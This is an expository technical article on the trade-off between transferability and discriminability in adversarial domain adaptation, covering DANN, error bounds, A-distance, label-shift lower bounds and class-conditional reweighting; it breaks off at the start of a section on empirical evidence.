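# Transferability versus discriminability in adversarial domain adaptation

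## Adversarial domain adaptation and the two properties at issue

Domain adaptation methods train a model on data from one setting, the source domain, for use in another, the target domain. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the source data has labels but the target data does not. This is common because examples are usually much easier to get than labels. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) gives the example of Cityscapes, a set of street photographs that each took about an hour and a half to annotate. Labelled synthetic street scenes take far less effort to produce, so it makes sense to train on those and adapt the model to real streets.

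Office-31 is a standard collection of photographs of 31 kinds of office object, such as mugs and staplers. In one of its adaptation tasks, the source domain is Amazon product photographs with category labels, mostly without a background, and the target domain is unlabeled webcam pictures of the same kinds of object. A network trained only on the Amazon pictures, with no adaptation, is the source-only model. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) measured its accuracy on the webcam pictures at 64.2%. The same network reached 96.1% when they trained it on pictures from a digital SLR camera instead. The lower accuracy therefore comes from the difference between Amazon's pictures and the webcam's, since webcam pictures are not especially hard to classify.

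Their remedy was adversarial alignment, which trains the network so that its internal description of an image does not reveal which domain the image came from. It raised accuracy to 73.0% on transfer from Amazon images to webcam images.

### How the standard method trains

The method is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Ganin and Lempitsky (2015), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, presented its central device, and the longer paper by Ganin and colleagues developed the theory and the experiments. A DANN has three parts:

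- a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector (256 numbers in the Office-31 experiments);
- a classifier, which turns the feature vector into a probability for each of the 31 categories;
- a domain discriminator, a second small network, which turns the same feature vector into a probability that the image came from one domain or the other.

Each training step in the image experiments used 128 images, 64 from the Amazon domain and 64 from the webcam domain. The feature extractor turned each image into a vector. Only the 64 Amazon vectors went to the classifier for the class loss $L_y$, because the webcam images were unlabelled. This loss was the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct category. All 128 vectors went to the discriminator, and the domain loss $L_d$ was the average negative logarithm of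 the probability that it assigned to the correct domain.

Write $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ for the adjustable weights of the extractor, the classifier and the discriminator. The objective is

$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d)=L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\,L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d).$$

Training lowers $E$ with respect to $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ and raises it with respect to $\theta_d$. Raising $E$ through $\theta_d$ lowers $L_d$, so the discriminator gets better at separating the domains while the extractor changes the features to make them harder to separate. The goal is a saddle point of this minimax problem, where neither side can improve $E$ in its own favor by changing only its own weights. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the domain loss counts.

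Ordinary training software only goes downhill, and going downhill on $L_d$ would teach the extractor to make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. On the forward pass it leaves the features alone. On the backward pass, when the software computes how each weight should change, the layer flips the sign of whatever comes back from the discriminator. With learning rate $\mu$, the extractor's update becomes

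$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right),$$

and everything else runs as usual. The layer has no weights of its own, which is a large part of why the method spread: almost any network that trains by backpropagation can take it.

In the image experiments, $\lambda$ followed the schedule $2/(1+e^{-10p})-1$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. It rises from 0 to about 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and passes 0.98 by the halfway point. The low initial values limit the discriminator's influence on the extractor while the discriminator is still untrained, but alignment carries nearly its full weight for most of the run. Ganin and colleagues did not tune this schedule. For their text experiments, they chose $\lambda$ with an indirect check. They labeled the target examples with the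 trained classifier, trained a second classifier on those labels, and measured how well it did on held-out source data. They could not set $\lambda$ in either case by checking whether the target classes were separating or merging, because that requires target labels.

The class loss falls when Amazon mugs and Amazon staplers land in different regions of feature space, and the adversarial part of the objective improves when webcam vectors and Amazon vectors occupy the same regions. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) summarizes this by saying that the class loss leads to discriminative features and the adversarial loss to transferable ones. This is true, but the class loss is computed only on source images, which here are the Amazon ones. If the extractor places webcam mugs among Amazon staplers and webcam staplers among Amazon mugs, and the two kinds are equally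 common, the class loss is the same as it would be for a correct match, and the discriminator can tell the domains apart no better. Both losses can therefore be at their best values while every webcam mug is labelled a stapler.

No term in the objective directly protects class separation on the target, but two things help indirectly. The same extractor processes both domains, so a filter that responds to a handle in a product photograph will probably also respond to one in a webcam picture. For Office-31, the extractor also starts from a network trained on a large general image collection. These often keep the classes separate enough, but they don't guarantee it, and the adversarial loss can counteract them.

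### The error bound behind the method

The case for alignment rests on a theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered two-class problems and a fixed set $\mathcal{H}$ of allowed classifiers, for instance all linear ones. For every classifier $h$ in the set, they proved, up to a term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+\varepsilon_{\text{ideal}}.$$

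The left side is the target error. The right side contains the source error, a divergence between the domains, and the ideal joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach. The divergence compares how often two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree with each other on source examples and on target examples. It is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs, and it does not depend on labels.

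To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains the ideal joint error. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

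DANN addresses two of the three quantities. Training on source labels lowers the source error, and the adversarial loss lowers a proxy for the divergence. DANN has no term for the ideal joint error and could hardly have one, since measuring that error requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate it well would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they treated it as negligible and left it out. This was reasonable because their features were fixed word counts, and a classifier that gives positive weight to praise and negative weight to complaint should work for both books and kitchenware.

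In a DANN, the features change during training, and the ideal joint error changes with them. As a hypothetical example, suppose that before alignment the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.10 and the ideal joint error is 0.04, so the target error is at most 0.19. Alignment then cuts half the divergence to 0.02 but blurs some target classes, which raises the ideal joint error to 0.20. With the source error unchanged, the bound on the target error rises to 0.27, even though the domains now look far more alike.

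Ganin and colleagues, who helped develop the method, state that low target error is possible only if some classifier does well on both domains. Jiang and colleagues describe a small ideal joint error as a common assumption in the field, without which adaptation is infeasible. Wilson and Cook add that such methods assume that domain-invariant features exist and that the classes are about equally common in both domains. Whether training keeps the ideal joint error small remains an open question.

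Alignment can improve class separation, as it did in a toy experiment by Ganin and colleagues. Their source data were two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, and they rotated the figure 35 degrees to make the target domain. In the hidden layer of an ordinary network, marked points from the tips of different crescents lay almost on top of each other. In the DANN's hidden layer, the same points sat in opposite corners, and its decision boundary classified both domains without error. But rotating two clean shapes is an easy case, because one boundary can separate the classes in both domains. Alignment can go wrong in more ways with 31 categories of cluttered webcam images.

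The bound also gives only an upper limit on the error. In the review experiments, with books or DVDs as the source, the measured distance alone exceeded one half, so the bound guaranteed less than random guessing would on a two-class problem. Ben-David and colleagues used the formula for the shape of the error curve and warned against reading its values as estimates of the error. The bound shows which quantities matter, but their sizes have to be measured for a given network and pair of domains.

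### Measuring transferability

Target accuracy can reflect both how well the domains are aligned and how much class information the features retain. When Ganin and colleagues adapted from house numbers in street photographs to handwritten digits, the source-only model scored 54.9%, DANN 73.9%, and a network with access to the target labels 99.4%. DANN's remaining gap of about 25 points could be due to misalignment between the domains, loss of information about the digits during alignment, or both. Distinguishing these causes requires separate measurements of the features.

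Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, gave the two properties the names that later work uses. Transferability is the ability of features to bridge the discrepancy across domains. The usual measure is the A-distance. To compute it, one freezes the feature extractor, collects feature vectors from both domains, and trains a fresh discriminator to tell them apart. If it errs on a fraction $e$ of held-out vectors, then

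$$d_A=2(1-2e).$$

A discriminator with an error rate of $e=0.1$ gives a distance of $2(1-0.2)=1.6$, and one with $e=0.4$ gives 0.4. The distance is 2 at $e=0$ and falls to 0 at $e=0.5$, where the discriminator is guessing. Low values mean high transferability. Ganin and colleagues trained a range of linear classifiers on half of the vectors and took the lowest error on the other half. The discriminator has to be a new one because the one from adversarial training was trained while the features kept changing, so its error may depend more on how well it had kept up with those changes than on the features themselves.

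The formula is a practical approximation of the divergence in the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a trained linear classifier gives a lower estimate of the divergence, while the theorem needs an upper one. A small A-distance therefore means that this discriminator detected little difference between the domains, though a more flexible one might detect more.

Good adaptation does not always come with a small A-distance, either. Ganin and colleagues reproduced an earlier result on product reviews, where features from a denoising autoencoder (a network that learns to restore corrupted inputs) helped adaptation but had a larger A-distance than the raw data. They remark that this seems to contradict the theory, but the bound allows target error to fall while divergence rises, for example when the features make the classes easier to separate in both domains. Running DANN on those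 features then reduced the distance and gave higher accuracy than an ordinary network on nine of twelve pairs of product types, so both transferability and discriminability seem to have mattered.

### Measuring discriminability

Discriminability is how easily a classifier trained with labels can separate the categories on fixed features. Chen and colleagues measured it in two ways.

One is a ratio of scatters from linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical technique. Between-class scatter, $S_b$, records how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and within-class scatter, $S_w$, how far individual examples lie from the average of their own class. Along a single direction $w$ in feature space the ratio is

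$$J(w)=\frac{w^\top S_b\,w}{w^\top S_w\,w},$$

and the reported figure is the largest value that any choice of direction, or set of directions $W$, can reach. Suppose that along some direction mugs average $+1$ and staplers $-1$, and the variance inside each class is 0.25. With equal numbers of each, the between-class variance is 1 and the ratio is 4. Move the averages to $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ with the same spread inside the classes, and the ratio drops to 1. Multiplying every feature by ten changes nothing, because both scatters grow by the same factor. The ratio does have a blind spot: it pools all the classes, so a few that lie very far apart can keep it high while two others overlap.

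The other measure is the error of a probe, a new classifier that researchers train on frozen features with true labels, including target labels, to find out what information the features still contain. Because it needs target labels, a probe is a diagnostic tool and can't be used in a real unsupervised problem. It measures something different from the accuracy of the network's own classifier, which learned from Amazon labels only. The result also depends on which labels the probe was trained on. In the example of the swapped mugs and staplers, the network's classifier gets them all wrong on the webcam pictures, but a probe trained on webcam labels alone would separate them easily because the two groups are still distinct. A single probe trained on both domains would fail because the same region of feature space contains mugs in one domain and staplers in the other. For such a shared probe,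 the source error plus the target error is an estimate of the ideal joint error. On the data used, this estimate can be too high but not too low, since a better classifier may exist.

### Directions inside a batch of features

Both measures give one number for a whole set of features. To find where in the features the class information is, Chen and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers down into directions.

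Stack the feature vectors of the 64 webcam images in a batch into a table with 64 rows and 256 columns. Now look for the direction in the 256-dimensional space along which these vectors, taken together, extend the most, in the sense that the sum of their squared components along it is largest. This direction is the first singular vector, and the square root of that sum is the first singular value. Next, look only among directions at right angles to the first and find the strongest of those, and so on. The procedure stops after at most 64 directions, since 64 vectors cannot span more. In symbols the table $F$ becomes $F=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ are the directions, the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds their strengths in descending order, and $U$ records how much of each direction every image contains. (Chen and colleagues, and some later papers such as *Towards Category and Domain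 Alignment* (2021), call these directions eigenvectors.)

The squares of the singular values add up to the total squared length of all the vectors in the batch. If three directions have strengths 10, 3 and 1, the squares are 100, 9 and 1, and the strongest direction holds 91% of the total. But strength measures only size. If every feature vector shares a large common component, as is likely when the features are all positive, the strongest direction will mostly reflect that component, and the difference between a mug and a stapler may lie along a direction with strength 1. A training method that flattens the weak directions would then remove what the classifier needs while barely changing the total squared length.

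### The benchmarks and the question

Much of the evidence comes from three image datasets. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues introduced Office-31 in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (2010). Its official page, *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, lists 4,652 images in three domains (web, digital SLR and webcam). Office-Home, from *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), has around 15,500 images of 65 everyday categories in four domains: artistic depictions, clip art, product pictures without backgrounds, and ordinary photographs. VisDA-2017 is used to test adaptation from synthetic to real images, and has 152,397 synthetic and 55,388 real images in 12 classes, according to *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021).

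Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Amazon-to-webcam task with ResNet-50, a deeper image network than the one Ganin and colleagues had used. DANN raised accuracy from 68.4% to 82.0%, even though they also found that its features separated the classes less well. Where the domains were already close, there was little room for improvement. From webcam to SLR, the source-only model scored 99.3% and DANN 99.1%, a difference within the noise. In the original tests on product reviews, with raw word features, DANN did slightly worse than the same network without adaptation on two of the twelve pairs, an outcome known as negative transfer. These results are equally compatible with two explanations: alignment may always reduce discriminability but usually bring a larger benefit, or the reduction may be specific to DANN's way of aligning or to particular pairs of domains. They leave open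 whether raising transferability lowers discriminability, and if so, why and when.

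## What theory proves about aligned features and error

A feature extractor that maps every image to the same vector aligns two domains perfectly. No discriminator can beat guessing, so the A-distance is 0, but no classifier can tell a mug from a stapler. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) begins with this constant map but acknowledges that it proves little, because source accuracy also collapses and the class loss of a DANN would steer training away from it. The paper then uses a one-dimensional example to prove that perfect alignment and low source error together do not guarantee low target error.

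### An aligned feature space that no single classifier can use

Each input in the example is one number $x$. Source inputs are uniform on $(-1,0)$ and belong to class 1 when $x>-\tfrac12$. Target inputs are uniform on $(1,2)$ and belong to class 1 when $x<\tfrac32$. On the raw inputs, a classifier that predicts class 1 exactly when $x$ is between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ has zero error in both domains, so the ideal joint error is 0.

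Now let the feature extractor be

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\le 0\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0.\end{cases}$$

It slides the source up by one and the target down by one, and both end up uniform on $(0,1)$. The alignment is exact. But source class 1 now fills the upper half of the interval, and target class 1 fills the lower half. Take the feature value 0.75. In the source it comes from $x=-0.25$, which is class 1, and in the target from $x=1.75$, which is class 0. A classifier has to give 0.75 a single label, and that label is wrong in exactly one of the two domains. The same holds at every other value (the midpoint has probability zero), so every classifier $h$ on these features satisfies

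$$\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)=1.$$

A classifier with no source error gets every target example wrong. The Ben-David bound still holds, but the ideal joint error has risen from 0 to 1, so the bound no longer rules out any target error.

A threshold at $\tfrac12$ still separates the classes perfectly within each domain, but the answers are reversed between the domains. The sliding map keeps all the class information but matches the classes to the wrong counterparts, like the swapped mugs and staplers of the earlier example. *DIRL* (Tanwani, 2020), a paper on transferring robot vision from simulation to real rooms, calls this cross-label matching and describes simulated apples being matched to real oranges. The constant map instead destroys class information, which no amount of labelled target data could recover. A probe trained on both domains fails in either case, so distinguishing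 them requires a probe trained on target labels alone.

Folding the target over instead of sliding it, so that $x$ goes to $2-x$, removes the problem without any change to the source. The target is again uniform on $(0,1)$, but its class 1 now sits in the upper half with the source's. Alignment is still perfect, the source loss is the same, and the joint error is 0. Each map extends to a continuous curve with two bends, which a very small network can represent. The counterexample therefore shows that the DANN objective gives the same value to a correct matching of the classes and a swapped one, not that alignment itself increases error.

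Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces the ideal joint error with the average disagreement between the true source and target labellings, measured on whichever domain gives the smaller value. On the slid features this disagreement is 1, which explains the failure. It is easier to interpret than the ideal joint error because it measures how much the labelling differs between domains and doesn't depend on the set of allowed classifiers. But both quantities require target labels to compute.

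### The lower bound when class shares differ

With label shift, the classes are more common in one domain than in the other, and then folding or sliding makes no difference: every perfect alignment costs something. To state this, Zhao and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ through their average $M$:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

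where $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$ is the average under $P$ of the logarithm of $P/M$. Its square root, $d_{JS}$, behaves like an ordinary distance. They put the largest possible value of $D_{JS}$ at 1, which means that the logarithms are to base 2.

Write $Y$ for the true classes and $Z$ for the features. If the class distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, that is, if $d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)\ge d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)$, then every classifier on those features satisfies

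$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2.$$

The proof walks from the true source classes to the true target classes by way of the predictions. The predicted classes depend only on the features, so their distributions in the two domains can't be further apart than the feature distributions are. Within one domain, the distance between true and predicted class distributions is at most the square root of the error there. By the triangle inequality,

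$$d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)\le d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)+\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T},$$

and since $\sqrt{\varepsilon_S}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$ is at most $\sqrt{2(\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T)}$, moving the feature term to the left and squaring gives the result. The condition makes sure that the quantity squared isn't negative.

Suppose mugs and staplers are equally common in the source, while the target has 90% mugs and 10% staplers. The average of these two class distributions is 70/30, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The source and target distributions have entropies of 1 and 0.469 bits, which average to 0.735. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the difference, 0.147. With perfect alignment the feature term is zero, so the joint error is at least half the divergence, about 0.07.

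A much simpler argument gives a much larger number. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier predicts "mug" for the same fraction $q$ of the images in each. Half of the source images are mugs, so at least $|0.5-q|$ of the source predictions are wrong. In the target, 90% of the images are mugs, so at least $|0.9-q|$ of the predictions are wrong. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 0.40 for any $q$. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this inequality for algorithmic fairness, with two groups of people in place of two domains, and showed that the general bound can't be improved.

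The figure of 0.40 is also attainable in the mug case. Let the extractor place all source images correctly, put five ninths of the target mugs with the source mugs, and put the remaining target mugs and all the target staplers with the source staplers. The features match exactly, the source error is 0 and the target error is 0.40. So the Jensen–Shannon bound is too low here by a factor of more than five, and it gets relatively worse as the shift gets milder, because it shrinks with the square of the difference in class shares:

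| Class shares, source and target | Jensen–Shannon bound | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 60/40 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 50/50 and 90/10 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Anyone who plugged class shares into the published formula would conclude that moderate label shift is harmless, and it isn't.

The argument extends to partial alignment. Predicted class shares can differ between domains by at most the total variation distance between the features, which is the largest difference between the two domains' probabilities for any one region of feature space. The joint error is therefore at least 0.40 minus that distance. For the best possible discriminator, the A-distance is exactly twice the total variation distance, so whatever the training method, the joint error can be zero only if the A-distance is at least 0.8. Features that reveal only the class have an A-distance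 of exactly 0.8, because the best discriminator guesses "target" for a mug and "source" for a stapler and is wrong 30% of the time.

This trade-off is unavoidable under label shift if transferability means indistinguishable features. But it constrains a classifier shared by both domains, and even here theory doesn't require the features to lose class information. The surplus target mugs could occupy a separate part of the stapler region, where a probe trained with target labels would still identify them.

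Zhao and colleagues remark that, when class shares differ a lot, minimizing the source error along with the feature distance "will only increase the target error". The theorem doesn't support a claim that strong, because it only gives a lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors. If that bound is 0.40 and a source-only model has no source error and a target error of 0.55, alignment could still reduce the target error to 0.40. Reducing it further would require giving up source accuracy. They also proved that separate feature extractors for the two domains don't help, and they point out that their bound is 0 in their sliding example, where the classes are balanced and the joint error is 1. In their digit experiments, target accuracy rose quickly and then declined during training. This is consistent with the bound but doesn't prove that label shift caused the decline.

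### What a feature map throws away

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, reached a similar conclusion at the same time, starting from information loss. In one of their examples, the inputs are points in a square. The source fills the upper-left and lower-right quarters, the target fills the other two, and the true class is 1 in the upper half. The extractor can keep only one coordinate. If it keeps the height, a threshold classifies both domains perfectly. If it keeps the horizontal position, a threshold still classifies the source perfectly, because class 1 is on the left there. In the target, class 1 is on the right, so the same threshold is always wrong. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains, and either choice minimizes the training objective.

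A better algorithm would not help. The labelling "class 1 is the upper half" and the labelling "class 1 is the left half" agree on every source point and disagree on every target point. A learner that sees source labels and unlabelled target points gets identical data in both cases, so it must fail badly in at least one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same argument against any learner that has labels only from the source. This argument also undercuts a common defence of alignment, that a good invariant representation exists. One does exist here (the height), but its existence isn't enough for the learner to find it.

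Additional information can resolve the ambiguity, and Tanwani used a few labelled target images to do so. Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024) analysed the case of several labelled source domains and a small labelled target sample in *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*. In their model, it is better to keep features whose relation to the label varies a little between domains than to learn only the strictly invariant ones, because fine-tuning on the target can correct for the variation.

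Johansson and colleagues also proved that, compared with using the full network class, fixing a feature map can't raise the divergence in the Ben-David bound and can't lower the ideal joint error. The classifiers that can be built on a fixed map are a subset of those the whole network can represent. A smaller set contains fewer pairs of classifiers that could disagree, which limits the divergence, and fewer candidates for the best shared classifier, which limits how low the ideal joint error can be. Because the comparison is with the full network class, the result doesn't rank DANN's features against those of a source-only model. Each of them is one fixed map, and either could have the lower ideal joint error.

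The loss comes from maps that aren't invertible, which send different inputs to the same feature vector. Under covariate shift, the label depends on the input in the same way in both domains, but after a non-invertible map it may no longer depend on the features in the same way. This is because the class probabilities at a feature vector are an average over all the inputs mapped to it, and the two domains weight those inputs differently. In the sliding example, the map is invertible within each domain but not on the two together, since it sends both $-0.25$ in the source and 1.75 in the target to 0.75.

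Johansson and colleagues built this into a bound of their own:

$$R_T\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(z)\,\ell(f(z),y)\big]+M\,d_{\text{supp}}+\eta.$$

The first term is the source loss, reweighted towards feature vectors that are common in the target. The second grows when target features land where the source has almost none; $M$ is the largest possible loss. The third, $\eta$, is the extra target loss that arises because examples with the same feature vector have different labels in the two domains. In the sliding example, the first two terms are 0 and $\eta$ is 1.

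The middle term requires only that the source cover the target, a weaker condition than equal densities. A source with 50% staplers covers a target with 10%, so this bound gives no reason to make the shares equal. But nobody can observe $\eta$ without target labels. It is zero for invertible maps, but an invertible map can't make two domains overlap if they didn't already. To create overlap, a map has to discard information, and it has to discard the right information. The paper conjectures but does not prove that $\eta$ grows as maps become less invertible, which would justify training features to reconstruct their inputs.

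### Aligning class by class

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, changed the goal of alignment. They ask that, for each class, the features have the same distribution in both domains:

$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every class } y.$$

They call this condition generalized label shift. Ordinary label shift requires the same of the raw inputs, which is unrealistic for product photographs and webcam pictures, but the features of mugs in the two kinds of image might well match. The condition allows class proportions to differ between domains, so a perfect classifier can satisfy it. In the one-dimensional example, the fold satisfies the condition but the slide doesn't.

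When the condition holds, the joint error of any classifier on the features is at most twice its error on its worst source class, so source labels are enough to control target error. The bound must use the worst class because a constant map also satisfies the condition, and only class accuracy rules it out.

Nobody can check generalized label shift directly without target labels, but training can enforce one of its consequences. Let $w_y$ be the share of class $y$ in the target divided by its share in the source. If generalized label shift holds, weighting every source example of class $y$ by $w_y$ gives the source features the same distribution as the target features. For the mugs and staplers, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, so the reweighted source is 90% mugs and the forced error of 0.40 disappears. The discriminator should therefore compare the target with the reweighted source.

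The weights can be estimated from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it gets 90% of each class right on the balanced source and is equally accurate on each class in the target. If 90% of the target images are mugs, it will label $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ of them as mugs. At those accuracy rates, only a 90/10 split produces that figure, so the weights must be 1.8 and 0.2. In matrix form, $w=C^{-1}\mu$, where $C$ holds the joint frequencies of predicted and true classes on the source and $\mu$ holds the frequencies of predictions on the target. Inverting $C$ is numerically unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve a small constrained least-squares problem after each epoch and average the result with the old weights.

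The procedure is partly circular, because the weight estimate is correct only if generalized label shift already holds, and the weights are meant to produce that condition. The paper proves that the estimate stops changing once source error is zero and the reweighted features match. It doesn't prove that the final weights are the true ones, and in the experiments they came close to the true weights but didn't fully converge.

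Reweighting still works well in practice. On 100 digit tasks built from random subsets of classes, reweighted DANN beat plain DANN every time, by 6.55 points on average, and the gain grew with the divergence between the class distributions. On the standard datasets, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.7 points. Discarding 70% of the source examples in half of the classes made the shift worse. Accuracy on VisDA was then 52.9% for plain DANN, 60.2% with estimated weights and 62.1% with the true weights. On Office-Home, plain DANN lost almost all of its advantage over the source-only model (51.8% against 51.3%), and reweighting raised its accuracy to 57.6%. These figures use the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. Identifying that point requires target labels, and using it favors methods whose accuracy later declines, as DANN's did.

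An ablation on the thinned digit data comes closest to showing the mechanism. DANN scored 83.2%. Applying the true weights only to the class loss gave 84.5%, and applying them only to the adversarial loss gave 94.4%. Most of the lost accuracy came from aligning the target with a source that had the wrong class shares.

Reweighting does not fix mismatched classes. In the sliding example, both weights are 1 and the features already match, but the joint error is still 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that reweighted alignment implies generalized label shift if the feature space divides into regions, one per class, and each region contains all of that class's examples from both domains. This condition assumes that the classes already correspond across domains, which they don't in the sliding example.

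### Can both properties be at their maximum?

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Understanding of Discriminability and Transferability for Visual Domain Adaptation*, dispute the idea that transferability and discriminability strictly conflict. They are partly replying to Chen and colleagues, whose empirical conclusion they call incomplete. They define both properties using the subspace spanned by a set of feature vectors, meaning all the directions that can be reached by combining them. Transferability is highest when the source and target examples of every class span the same subspace, and discriminability is highest when the subspaces of different classes are at right angles.

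To turn this into a loss they use the nuclear norm $\|Z\|_*$, the sum of the singular values of a table of feature vectors. Take two vectors of length 1. At right angles, they form a table with singular values 1 and 1, so the norm of the table equals the sum of the separate norms. If they point the same way, the only nonzero singular value is $\sqrt2$, and the table's norm falls short of the sum by $2-\sqrt2\approx0.59$. The shortfall therefore measures overlap. Between classes it should be small, and between the source and target examples of one class it should be large. With $Z_i$ for all the examples of class $i$, and $Z_i^s$ and $Z_i^t$ for its source and target parts, the loss to minimize is

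$$\Big(\sum_i\|Z_i\|_*-\|Z\|_*\Big)-\lambda\sum_i\Big(\|Z_i^s\|_*+\|Z_i^t\|_*-\|Z_i\|_*\Big).$$

The main theorem assumes a cap on the largest singular value, and its result depends on $\lambda$, the weight on transfer. At $\lambda=0$, the loss has useless solutions, such as one where every class but one shrinks to zero. For $0<\lambda\le1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, features with maximum transferability and discriminability attain the lowest possible loss. Above that value, the features that minimize the loss have overlapping class subspaces, so too much weight on transfer reduces discriminability. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training a network will reach the minimum loss. Luo and colleagues found that their method did best in practice with $\lambda$ near 1.

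This is consistent with the counterexample from Zhao and colleagues, which concerns what follows from aligning whole domains and fitting the source. Luo and colleagues prove that good features exist. The one-dimensional example illustrates both results, since the fold is a good alignment and the slide is a bad one.

The two papers also mean different things by transferability under label shift, because the subspace definition ignores how common each class is, while the lower bound concerns only that. For example, the features of all mugs could lie along one direction and those of all staplers along a perpendicular one, in both domains. Transferability and discriminability are then at their maximum by the subspace definitions, and the classification error can be zero. But if the class shares are 50/50 in one domain and 90/10 in the other, the A-distance is 0.8, so these features are far from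 aligned by the usual measure.

The subspace definition is also limited because equal subspaces don't guarantee that a source classifier will work on the target. If source mugs lie at $+1$ along a direction and target mugs at $-1$, they span the same subspace, but a source classifier could well reject every target mug.

A larger difficulty is that computing the loss requires knowing which target examples belong to class $i$. Luo and colleagues use the true target labels in the theory, but in practice they use pseudo-labels, which are the network's own predictions. They argue informally that a few wrong pseudo-labels do little harm, because correctly labelled examples dominate the largest singular values. This is plausible for scattered errors but fails for systematic ones. If mugs and staplers are swapped, the loss computed from pseudo-labels is as low as it would be for a correct match.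 The method improved accuracy on standard benchmarks, so pseudo-labels are evidently good enough there, but the proof doesn't explain why.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

More recent theory has mostly restated the gap or made assumptions that remove it. In *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Representation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) used information theory to analyse the standard objective. They call a representation discriminative if it retains everything that source and target inputs have in common, and transferable if it retains nothing specific to one domain. They prove that alignment plus the source class loss improves both properties for source features but only transferability for target features, because no class loss applies to target features.

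The theorem assumes that each domain's inputs fully determine the label, and it treats source and target inputs as paired variables. The paper's example is an MRI scan and an X-ray for each cancer patient, but Office-31 has no such pairs. More importantly, the theorem shows that target features aren't guaranteed to keep class information, which is weaker than showing that they lose it. Qiang and colleagues conclude that a loss term for target discriminability is necessary, but the example of the square shows that no term computed without target labels can be sufficient in general.

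They also note that label shift occurs within batches even when the full datasets are balanced. If a batch of ten source examples splits 5:5 between two classes and the target batch splits 3:7, matching the two exactly puts some target examples in the wrong class. They therefore use a distance that is zero whenever the source features cover the target features, which is similar to the idea of Johansson and colleagues.

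*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-stage method. In the first stage, the extractor learns from unlabelled images of both domains, using an adversarial loss and a contrastive loss that pulls together altered versions of the same image. The second stage freezes the extractor and fits a classifier on source labels. The error bound shrinks as $m^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $m$ is the number of labelled source examples, $d$ the number of features and $\beta$ the smoothness of the functions involved. The result is attractive because the number of input pixels, $p$, doesn't appear in the rate.

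But the step from source to target assumes that the feature distributions are equal and that the labels depend on the features in the same way in both domains. The slide satisfies the first assumption and violates the second as badly as possible. The rate also requires at least $m^{2(\beta+p+d+2)/(2\beta+d)}$ unlabelled images. With a ten-by-ten grey image ($p=100$), four features and $\beta=2$, the exponent is 27, so a hundred labelled images would require $10^{54}$ unlabelled ones. No dataset approaches that size, and the theorem does not show whether alignment preserves the classes.

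### How often trained networks meet the conditions

These results are all about maps that exist or conditions that might hold. None gives the probability that gradient descent, starting from a pretrained network, ends at something like the slide rather than the fold. Some of the same papers contain a little empirical evidence on that question.

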